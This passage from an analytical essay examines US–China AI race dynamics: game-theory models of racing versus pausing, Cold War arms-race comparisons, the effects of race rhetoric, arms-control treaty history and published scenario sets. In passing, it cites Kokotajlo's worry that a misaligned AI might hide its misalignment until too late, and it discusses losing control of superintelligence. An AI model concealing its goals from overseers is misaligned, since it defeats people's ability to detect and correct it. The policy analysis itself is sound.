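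- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 it gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states and can be greater than 1, which means that a disaster can be worse than a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, makes the result of the contest less predictable.

In this model, one of two states develops superintelligence even with a pause, though more carefully. There is a 15% chance of disaster if the winner raced and none if it paused. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability against a rival that pauses.

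The model has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. "Trust" is the trust dilemma, where both pausing and both racing are stable. In "Subversion" only the frontrunner pauses. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges:

| Stable outcome | Rivals level (Δ = 0) | One clearly ahead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
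| Either both race or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Only the frontrunner pauses | never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 can pause alone and still have a 62% chance of winning against a laggard that races. But the pause also tempts the laggard to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The laggard will hold back only if C is above 3.6. Level rivals have no lead to protect them, so each must fear disaster much more before it will pause while the other races.

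A smaller prize makes a joint pause easier to sustain. When rivals are level, cutting the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a stable pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 has about the same effect, because it makes a lead less decisive, much as luck does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it.

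The fixed 15% is harder to defend. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys. The median forecast of extinction is around 5%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. An earlier group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These are estimates of how AI will turn out overall, so they don't measure how much danger racing adds or show that a pause would remove all of it.

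The 15% figure sets both the risk and the speed that a racer gains by accepting it. Doubling it to 30% makes a joint pause between level rivals stable at a C of only 0.6, but a state won't pause against a racer until C reaches about 21, up from 8.9. So a more dangerous race makes an agreement easier and restraint by one side harder, but only because the model assumes that doubling the risk also doubles the speed gained.

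Limiting states to two policies matters even more. With level rivals again and C at 2, if one state pauses, the other expects a payoff of 0.50 by pausing too and 0.45 by racing, so the joint pause is stable. But if a state can accept a 5% risk instead of 15%, its chance of winning rises to 62% and its expected payoff to 0.53, so it will cheat a little. If states can adjust their precautions as finely as the teams in the 2013 model can, a joint pause is stable only when C is at least 4.

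Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a third policy, continuing to develop AI but with more safety work, might be the rational choice for a state in some conditions. They defend limiting the choice to two options as closer to how governments decide. That is reasonable for a formal moratorium with a clear line between stopping and continuing, but less so for the many small safety decisions inside an AI laboratory.

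They also argue that governments increasingly see C as high. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the UK's AI safety summit that November. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and later signs are mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view, from September 2026, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests a W close to 1. But the LessWrong post notes that Xi Jinping recently mentioned the risk of losing control of AI.

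### When safety has time to catch up

A state in Roussel and colleagues' model chooses once, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at any moment. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, slower than racing. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove that danger at once, because the firm's existing technology remains unsafe until the threshold catches up.

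A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both firms race, and at g(α − β) if both pace at speed g. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of their profits but brings a risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that risk as the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster at which a race from the safety threshold would be worth as much to a firm as it is under the real, changing risk.

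In the model, only racing is stable at low risk, where the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). Only pacing is stable at high risk, where the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, and both are stable at the middling levels in between.

The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival never slows. By pacing, that leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth and avoids the risk for as long as it stays ahead. The rival reduces the leader's profits by the same amount whether or not the leader paces, so β drops out of the comparison.

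With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. At an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between them, firms with identical technology and profits could settle into either a permanent race or permanent restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. If both firms race immediately, it can expect 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit flow. If it instead paces until its rival catches up and then races, while the rival races throughout, it can expect 0.3396. Slowing down gives the firm a short period without risk, but it loses its lead and the race then resumes.

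If the rival also starts pacing once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370. The firm behaves identically up to that point, so the whole difference comes from what the rival does next. The firm loses about 1.5% if it slows and the rival doesn't follow, but gains about 7% if the rival does. Slowing is therefore worthwhile if the rival is more than about 17% likely to follow, and racing is rational in this model only if the firm is more pessimistic than that.

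Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither would want an agreement even if somebody could enforce it. When the firms weigh the risk of a disaster, they count only their own lost profits. The public would bear the other losses but isn't a player in the game. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms took those losses into account.

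Faster safety progress favours restraint, because a firm gives up less by keeping to the speed of safety. If the risk above the threshold is constant at 0.45, only racing is stable when g is 0.5. If g rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the same risk rules out unconditional racing. This is more encouraging than Stafford and colleagues' finding that a partial safety breakthrough can tempt states to deploy sooner. But the model holds g fixed, and a real race might lower it by drawing researchers away from safety work.

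The leader also prefers to keep racing if safety is already far behind, because waiting for it to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continuing danger. Firms that could have slowed down voluntarily early on may therefore have no reason to do so later, when the danger is greater.

### What rivals can see

AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which a rival can't see the model. A firm that has promised to pace its development can race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and responds, the firm that cheated has a lead it can keep.

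Whether this ends restraint depends on the risk. Below the lower cutoff, firms would not pace themselves anyway. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can continue however long the lag is. If the risk is between the two and never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing continues only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the lag can be at most about 0.61 of the model's unit of time, which has no fixed equivalent in months. A firm can therefore gain by letting outsiders watch its internal work, because its rival then has less reason to suspect it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest stationing evaluators from organisations such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, inside the companies.

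Openness can backfire in the 2013 model because its teams choose only once and can't react to what their rivals do. A firm that can keep adjusting its speed can offer to slow down as long as it sees its rival doing the same.

More transparency isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both always stop by a definite point, because each knows that its own stop will prompt the other's. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. With fairly good but imperfect information, each firm is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

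They then add doubt about whether the rival is a reckless type that will never stop. When trust is low, rational firms always race to disaster. When trust is middling, they may stop immediately or race forever. Faster detection can then make things worse before it makes them better, because firms lose little by waiting for proof and none wants to stop first.

*Racing to Ruin* opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh read this as a preference for slowing down if others do, which would be a trust dilemma. The remarks are weak evidence for that, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also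 like everybody to pause, and then want to break the agreement. If both men would in fact slow down when others did, their companies need a way to check that rivals are slowing down more than they need penalties.

It may be difficult to tell whether a rival has slowed down. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability as they count planes or missiles, and that current assessments of it are often wrong. Two honest rivals could disagree about whether either had kept its promise.

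### Firms in one model, states in another

Fudenberg and Koh model firms, although they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Katzke and Futerman, Abraham and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues write about states. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends a firm's profits and is no worse for the firm than bankruptcy. A state may fear that either a disaster or a rival's success would threaten its survival.

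In Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, greater fear of a rival makes joint restraint easier. Raising β from 1 to 1.8, so that a rival's progress does almost as much harm as one's own does good, reduces the lower cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the upper cutoff at 1.0. The players become much more willing to slow down together, but no more willing to slow down alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a larger winner's advantage makes a joint pause harder to sustain. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues' model has a single prize, which a state can take from its rival by going faster. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and a firm that speeds up does not slow its rival's progress. Whether bitter rivals have more or less reason to agree therefore depends partly on whether one of them can win outright.

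States are also less unified than the models assume. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American government faces a presidential election every four years and may put winning it ahead of the country's long-term interest. A pause could therefore be in both countries' interests but not in the interests of the people who would have to sign it.

In all of these models, rivals can restrain themselves voluntarily if they fear disaster enough. In several, the same rivals with the same fears could also race. When both outcomes are possible, credible evidence that a competitor has slowed can change what a firm or government does. If the risk seems low enough, that evidence changes nothing, because each side would race anyway. Nobody has measured the effective hazard for real AI companies or the value real governments assign to C, so we can't use the models to tell which of these situations we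 are in.

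## Does the Cold War arms race fit AI, and what does the comparison do?

Nobody can measure what AI rivals fear or want, so people often argue from history, usually the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. That history can support opposite policies. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that the White House, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, compares AI with the space race and wants America to win again. People who want a deal with China point out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements.

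### What counts as an arms race

In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, wrote a pair of equations for how two countries arm against each other. If one country spends x on arms and its rival spends y, the first country's spending changes at the rate

ky − ax + g,

and the rival's follows the same rule with x and y swapped. Here k is how strongly a country reacts to the other's arms, a is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and g is its standing grievance. Suppose two identical countries have a = 1 and g = 10. If k is 0.5, both settle at a spending level of 20. At 0.9 they settle at 100, and at 1 or more they never settle. Slightly more suspicion can therefore turn a stable rivalry into a runaway one, although neither country has decided to attack.

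In 1979 Michael Wallace proposed a test to separate an arms race from ordinary military modernisation. In a race, two roughly equal rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth was 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while in an arms race it exceeded 10% and could reach 25%. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, applied the test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). The United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry. But US defence spending on AI research in 2020 was about $5 billion, or 0.7% of the defence budget, which is far too little to make total spending grow abnormally fast.

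Military AI has grown quickly since then. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year (evidently on a narrower count than the $5 billion). But Wallace's threshold applies to the whole military budget, and Scharre has since told Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1% of it. So there is no AI arms race by this definition, but the definition is a poor guide to danger. Private companies do most of the spending on AI, and little of that money goes to weapons. These companies could build an uncontrollable superintelligence even if military spending didn't rise.

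Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, a term that the political scientist Robert Jervis made famous in 1978. A state that arms to protect itself makes others less safe, and they respond. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI may well meet the second condition, because a system that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to fix can find the same flaws in a rival's.

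Jervis also described two kinds of contest that look alike from the outside. In a spiral, both sides want only to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility, and reassurance can calm them. In the other, one side wants to expand, and reassurance encourages it. People usually cite Europe before 1914 as the example of a spiral and Hitler's Germany as the example of an aggressor. States in a spiral face something like a trust dilemma, whereas an aggressor races whatever its rival does.

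Charles Glaser, another political scientist whom Scharre discusses, argues that arming in a security dilemma can be rational even when the rival will arm in response.

### Two races against an imagined rival

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, began as a race against Germany. German officials decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies didn't know that. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found the papers of a leading German physicist in newly captured Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one. The project continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It tested its first bomb that July and supplied the two that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

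Joseph Rotblat appears to have been the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience once the German threat had gone. He later wrote that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the physics worked, and others because they hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. The project cost about $2 billion and had more than 100,000 workers at its peak, which gave officials a strong interest in showing results.

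The United States had reasons beyond momentum to keep building the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. It was still at war with Japan, and some officials already had the Soviet Union in mind. A race can pick up new purposes, so it may continue after the original rival has dropped out. If China gave up on advanced AI, American AI companies would still want customers and investors.

During the "missile gap" scare, Americans were right that the Soviet Union was competing but greatly overestimated its pace. In August 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence estimated that the country could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September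 1961, American analysts had used photographs from the first spy satellites to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, still well above the true number of four.

The build-up continued after the false alarm was corrected. Kennedy's government learned that the United States was ahead and still ordered about 1,000 new missiles. The Soviet Union had been far behind, but within about ten years of the false alarm it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, with roughly 1,600 in the early 1970s compared with 1,054. The false alarm wasn't the only cause, since the US Air Force wanted more missiles anyway and Soviet leaders had their own reasons for catching up.

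There is a small parallel in AI. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch, according to Transformer. Officials can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in 1953, but the test came the next month. The missile gap alone therefore does not show that China's AI programme must be weaker than it looks.

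### Where AI differs from the bomb

Heather Roff, then a researcher at Cambridge, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) that the arms-race framing was inaccurate and potentially dangerous. AI is many technologies, and most of its uses are probably not military. Scharre compares it to electricity. A country can give up a warhead without losing anything its factories or hospitals need. It would lose far more by giving up an AI model, because the same model can write software, help a chemist and plan a cyberattack.

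Ownership differs too. Governments own all nuclear weapons, even those that private contractors helped build, while private companies own most of the leading AI models. A president can end a weapons programme by cutting its budget, but stopping an AI company with its own investors would take a law, a court order or a threat.

Satellites could count Soviet missiles, which is how the missile gap ended. They can also photograph data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside are running. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a selective writer can use them to support any conclusion. An "AI gap" might therefore last much longer than the missile gap did.

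AI is also easier to copy. The first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that spies had supplied, yet it came four years after the original. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its rivals too. They acknowledge exceptions, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades. Release dates also understate a lead because, as *AI 2027* points out, OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months before releasing it.

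Arbel and Tokson also object that AI has no finish line. But building the bomb first gave the United States less of an advantage than people remember. It had a monopoly for four years but gained no lasting control over the Soviet Union, and most of the arms race came afterwards. Arbel and Tokson argue that to win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or frighten it into submission.

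An intelligence explosion could change that by letting the leader advance faster than rivals could copy its work. They doubt this would last, because chips, factories and electricity would become the bottleneck and rivals would soon start the same process. How well AI fits the nuclear comparison depends heavily on whether they are right, and the history of the bomb can't settle that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, thinks the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is the danger to the owner. In the July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, he says that a country's nuclear weapons could in theory explode on it by accident, but that this is extremely unlikely. He thinks that, under current conditions, our AIs will more likely than not turn on us.

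That slightly overstates how safe nuclear weapons have been. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding. But engineers could examine that bomb afterwards and improve the next one. Kokotajlo worries that a misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it was too late to fix.

If he is right, the country that leads in AI is likely to face the danger first, which gives it a reason to slow down that the leader in warheads never had. But that reason will only sway leaders who believe it. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

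Kokotajlo also points out that a president can't use a nuclear arsenal to win a political struggle at home, since threatening to bomb the country's own cities wouldn't win votes. Superintelligence would be useful in every kind of contest, including domestic politics. He thinks this gives Americans who care about democracy a strong reason to want a deal. It could also give a government that expected to control the AI a reason to refuse one.

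Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two had been more or less enemies, and Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet their staffs were constantly in touch about who would attack where and who would send which supplies. He expects a US–China deal on AI to work the same way, with hundreds of officials on each side calling each other all the time.

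The wartime alliance with the Soviets is a helpful example of how to work closely with a country you don't trust. But the allies had an obvious common enemy, which had already invaded one of them, whereas many officials doubt that misaligned AI is a threat at all. The alliance also required its members to produce more and fight harder, while a slowdown would require restraint. And the Americans and British kept the most dangerous technology of the war, the atomic bomb, secret from the Soviets, who stole information about it.

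### Why some people keep the comparison

Defenders of the comparison focus mostly on the stakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that in a race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Graham Allison of Harvard sees AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen". The term refers to the Greek historian Thucydides, who traced a war to the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. If AI could find a rival's hidden submarines or stop all its missiles, it could neutralise that rival's nuclear deterrent. It would then matter little that a private company had built the AI or that the same system also had everyday commercial uses.

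Rendall and colleagues accept much of this in their October 2026 paper and use it to argue against racing. They argue that a country racing to superintelligence could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks but not the third. They think war becomes more likely if governments automate decisions about nuclear weapons, or if AI makes military strength so hard to judge that both sides expect to win.

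Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme today, because both have nuclear weapons and policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might provoke a similar response. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, is less worried, because he expects simple countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack. Persuading officials to take superintelligence seriously would therefore probably make them more careful with their own country's systems, but also more afraid of other countries' systems.

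The Cold War also offers useful precedents for safety. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues would like countries to share alignment methods for the same reason, since no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Other writers would have countries copy Cold War deterrence by threatening to wreck each other's data centres.

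A Hoover Institution paper (2026) calls for someone of Henry Kissinger's breadth to write the strategy book for AI. The paper also notes that academic theorists never accepted his theory of limited nuclear war, but that the theory became integral to NATO's plans for defending Europe. That history should make readers cautious, because a way of thinking about a weapon can affect what armies prepare to do even if it is unsound.

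### Does talk of a race help to cause one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even without a race, and could also help to start one. A trust dilemma shows how talk could start a race. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, a country should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Suppose Chinese officials put that chance at 50%, and then an American president promises to dominate the world through AI. If the speech lowers their estimate to 25%, racing becomes China's better choice, even though neither country's chips or laboratories have changed. Americans can then cite China's racing as proof that the president was right.

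The argument doesn't apply to a prisoner's dilemma, so someone who is sure that China will race regardless has little reason to worry about what American politicians say.

Talk may also change how much people mind losing. "Better dead than Red" was a Cold War slogan for people who would rather risk nuclear war than live under communism. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, the slogan corresponds to an enmity above 1, which is outside the model's range.

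The comparison also affects arguments inside each country. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on China, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that the race story creates incentives that work against safety. In the United States, companies have used the same story to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

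Scharre thinks armed forces could skip tests merely because they believe they are in a race. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that rushing can kill people but not that a foreign rival caused the rush.

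Foreign governments have supplied some of the race talk. In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world" (CNAS, *Killer Apps*, 2019). Ó hÉigeartaigh has more recently concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That can be true even though China wants to lead in AI, because wanting to lead an industry is different from racing to build superintelligence.

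The press record doesn't show which came first either. *Mainframes*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 for descriptions of AI as a competition. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China announced its goal. Some of the people who made the phrase "AI arms race" familiar were trying to prevent such a race. Also in 2015, prominent researchers signed an open letter that opposed autonomous weapons and warned of a "global AI arms race".

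Experiments offer limited evidence of what the comparison does. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 survey report, American respondents read one of three short news articles or none. An article about the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk, reduced agreement that the US should invest more in military AI by 27%. An article urging America to stay ahead of China had little effect, as did one that gave the same warning about war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone. Since the two similar warnings had different results, the 27% reduction may depend on the exact wording or on Musk.

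The study also can't show how talk of an arms race affects people, because the researchers first told all respondents, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. It does suggest that one more patriotic message makes little difference to people who have just heard that. Respondents didn't see racing and cooperation as opposites. Their answers on military investment and on working with China were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05).

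*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a much smaller test, with 42 people from an online group for readers of LessWrong. About half first imagined being a US president whose advisers wanted to attack China over an AI breakthrough. This made them slightly more hopeful about cooperation. They put the chance of a joint pause in the next 100 years at 19%, compared with 13% in the other group, and the chance of mutual inspections at 28%, compared with 23%. Even so, 38% of them chose to order the attack. A later test of a similar scenario on about 40 Americans found no significant change in attitudes to cooperation.

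None of these experiments involved Chinese respondents or serving officials, whose beliefs matter most to the argument. Fernández Domingos and Han found that people tend to copy a rival's reckless move, but their players couldn't talk to each other.

Polls show that many Americans care about being ahead in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated US leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% gave it a 10. The Pew Research Center (2026) found a party divide that June, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats calling it important to be the AI leader. RAND's questions about leadership didn't involve giving anything up for it. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China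 might take the lead. If race talk weakens safety rules, it probably does so mainly through politicians and lobbyists, since most voters say they would accept that risk.

In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope that the prediction will fulfil itself. They say they "emphatically are not doing this" and hope that the events they describe never happen. There is no reason to doubt them, but their intention doesn't control what readers conclude. Vice President JD Vance has read the scenario, and he has also worried that an American pause could leave people "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Outsiders can't tell whether the scenario increased that fear, reduced it or had no effect. Readers who think both sides could stop will see a story in which racing kills everyone as a warning, but readers who are sure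 that China won't stop may see it as a reason to hurry.

### How long agreements between enemies last

Enemies can keep agreements for a long time. In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which limited each to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads under the treaty's counting rules and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. The Soviet Union collapsed five months later, but the treaty survived. Its successor, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Apart from a 14-month gap, one of the two treaties was in force from December 1994 to February 2026. But inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

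The Iran nuclear deal failed much faster. In July 2015 Iran promised the United States and five other powers that it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a weapon, in return for sanctions relief. The deal took effect in January 2016, and international inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60% by 2021.

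Inspections were already working when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, so better ones wouldn't have saved it. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never ratified, which made it easy for a new president to drop. Ratification is only partial protection, though, since the United States has also withdrawn from arms treaties that the Senate did ratify.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, expects China to cheat on any limits on AI. Its July paper argues that American companies would more or less obey such limits because courts would enforce them, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. The paper compares this expected cheating to German rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet behaviour under nuclear arms control. It also argues that China would gain by slowing everyone else while it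 sped up, because it is behind in models and chips.

There is good evidence that the Soviet Union cheated on some treaties. It ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban. But that ban had no inspectors, while START had them and largely held. So the record is a strong argument against trusting promises that nobody checks, and a weaker one against limits that inspectors can verify.

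START also allowed more time to catch cheating than an AI agreement might. Each side kept thousands of warheads, so it could still have retaliated if the other had secretly built a few dozen more. That left years to discover cheating and respond. If a few months of secret work could start an intelligence explosion, an AI treaty would have to detect cheating much faster than START had to.

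## How did the frame enter scenario sets, and how do they use it?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and co-author of the 2013 race model, gave the frame its first large audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He went beyond the model's point about safety to make a wider case for collaboration, which he thought would also make war less likely and spread the benefits of AI more fairly.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, turned the frame into research questions in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), including how rivals could avoid a race or end one that had begun. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied the problem to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five things that make cooperation more likely: confidence that the others will cooperate, a large gain if everyone does, a small loss from cooperating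 alone, a small gain from cheating, and a heavy loss if nobody cooperates. The first is a belief about rivals, and the other four are the payoffs in the tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. A company or regulator could try to change these payoffs.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead, partly to allow time for safety work. He thinks two years would be long enough to stop and fix a safety problem, but two months would be too short. He also expects AI that can do AI research to produce superintelligence by about the end of the decade, giving its owner an overwhelming military advantage, so he thinks a dictatorship must not get there first.

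He doubts that a treaty could provide the same margin. While the race is close, either side could break out of an agreement by starting an intelligence explosion, and might gain a decisive advantage before the other could respond. So he wants the United States to guard its laboratories against spies, build its data centres at home and bring the work under a government project. He leaves cooperation until the American lead is beyond doubt, when the United States and its allies could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for not building a superintelligence of its own.

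The plan works only if the lead survives. In *Advanced AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) imagine a similar plan going wrong. In late 2026 the president starts a secret "AI Manhattan Project" with the three leading American companies, and China soon finds out. In 2027, as the project's secure data centres near completion, an insider helps Chinese agents steal models from one of the companies. By June China has caught up. A fictional scenario can't refute Aschenbrenner's argument, and he could reply that the company needed better security from the start. The timing is plausible, though, because a rival that sees secure data centres being built has a reason to steal before they are finished.

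A lead can also shrink while its owner is using it. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts the United States decisively ahead of China in compute, but says China's capacity to produce energy is likely to give it an advantage over longer periods. Its source for the energy claim is a blog post by Sam Altman, whose company would benefit from a faster American build-out. In both of the Office's slow-progress scenarios, the slowdown makes a rival more likely to overtake the United States. If that is right, a long pause for safety would reduce the lead by more than the length of the pause.

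### Five sets compared

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), which its staff wrote in 2023 for that November's AI safety summit, had a geopolitical axis for whether countries would cooperate or clash over big issues in general. The 2026 version narrowed the axis to how far they will cooperate on AI, with a contest to build the most powerful and militarised systems at the low end. The Office also cut the cooperation score of the old scenario closest to its new "Take-Off" from 2 to 1 out of 5, because the AI race had become a key theme.

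Özcan and colleagues instead arrange their scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios. A summary on Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction.

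The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe four ways governments might respond to AI. Countries could build an international "off switch" and later use it to halt frontier AI. The United States could race ahead with a national project. Governments could regulate lightly, much as they do now. Or they could hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

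| Set | What separates the scenarios | Role of race or cooperation | Main actors | Combination left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | Capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics | Axis | Companies, states, open-source developers | Close cooperation with any level of safety (no scenario scores above 3 out of 5 for cooperation) |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation | Axis | American and Chinese companies and governments, with middle powers such as the UK | Close cooperation with poor security |
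| Özcan and colleagues | Speed and concentration of development | Branch in "Diplomacy", theme of "Arms Race", background in "Take-off" | American and Chinese governments, the EU, invented companies | One country making powerful AI safe by slowing down alone |
| Pavel and colleagues | How centralised development is and whom it strengthens | Background | The United States and its rivals | In the three summarised scenarios, an agreement that comes before an accident |
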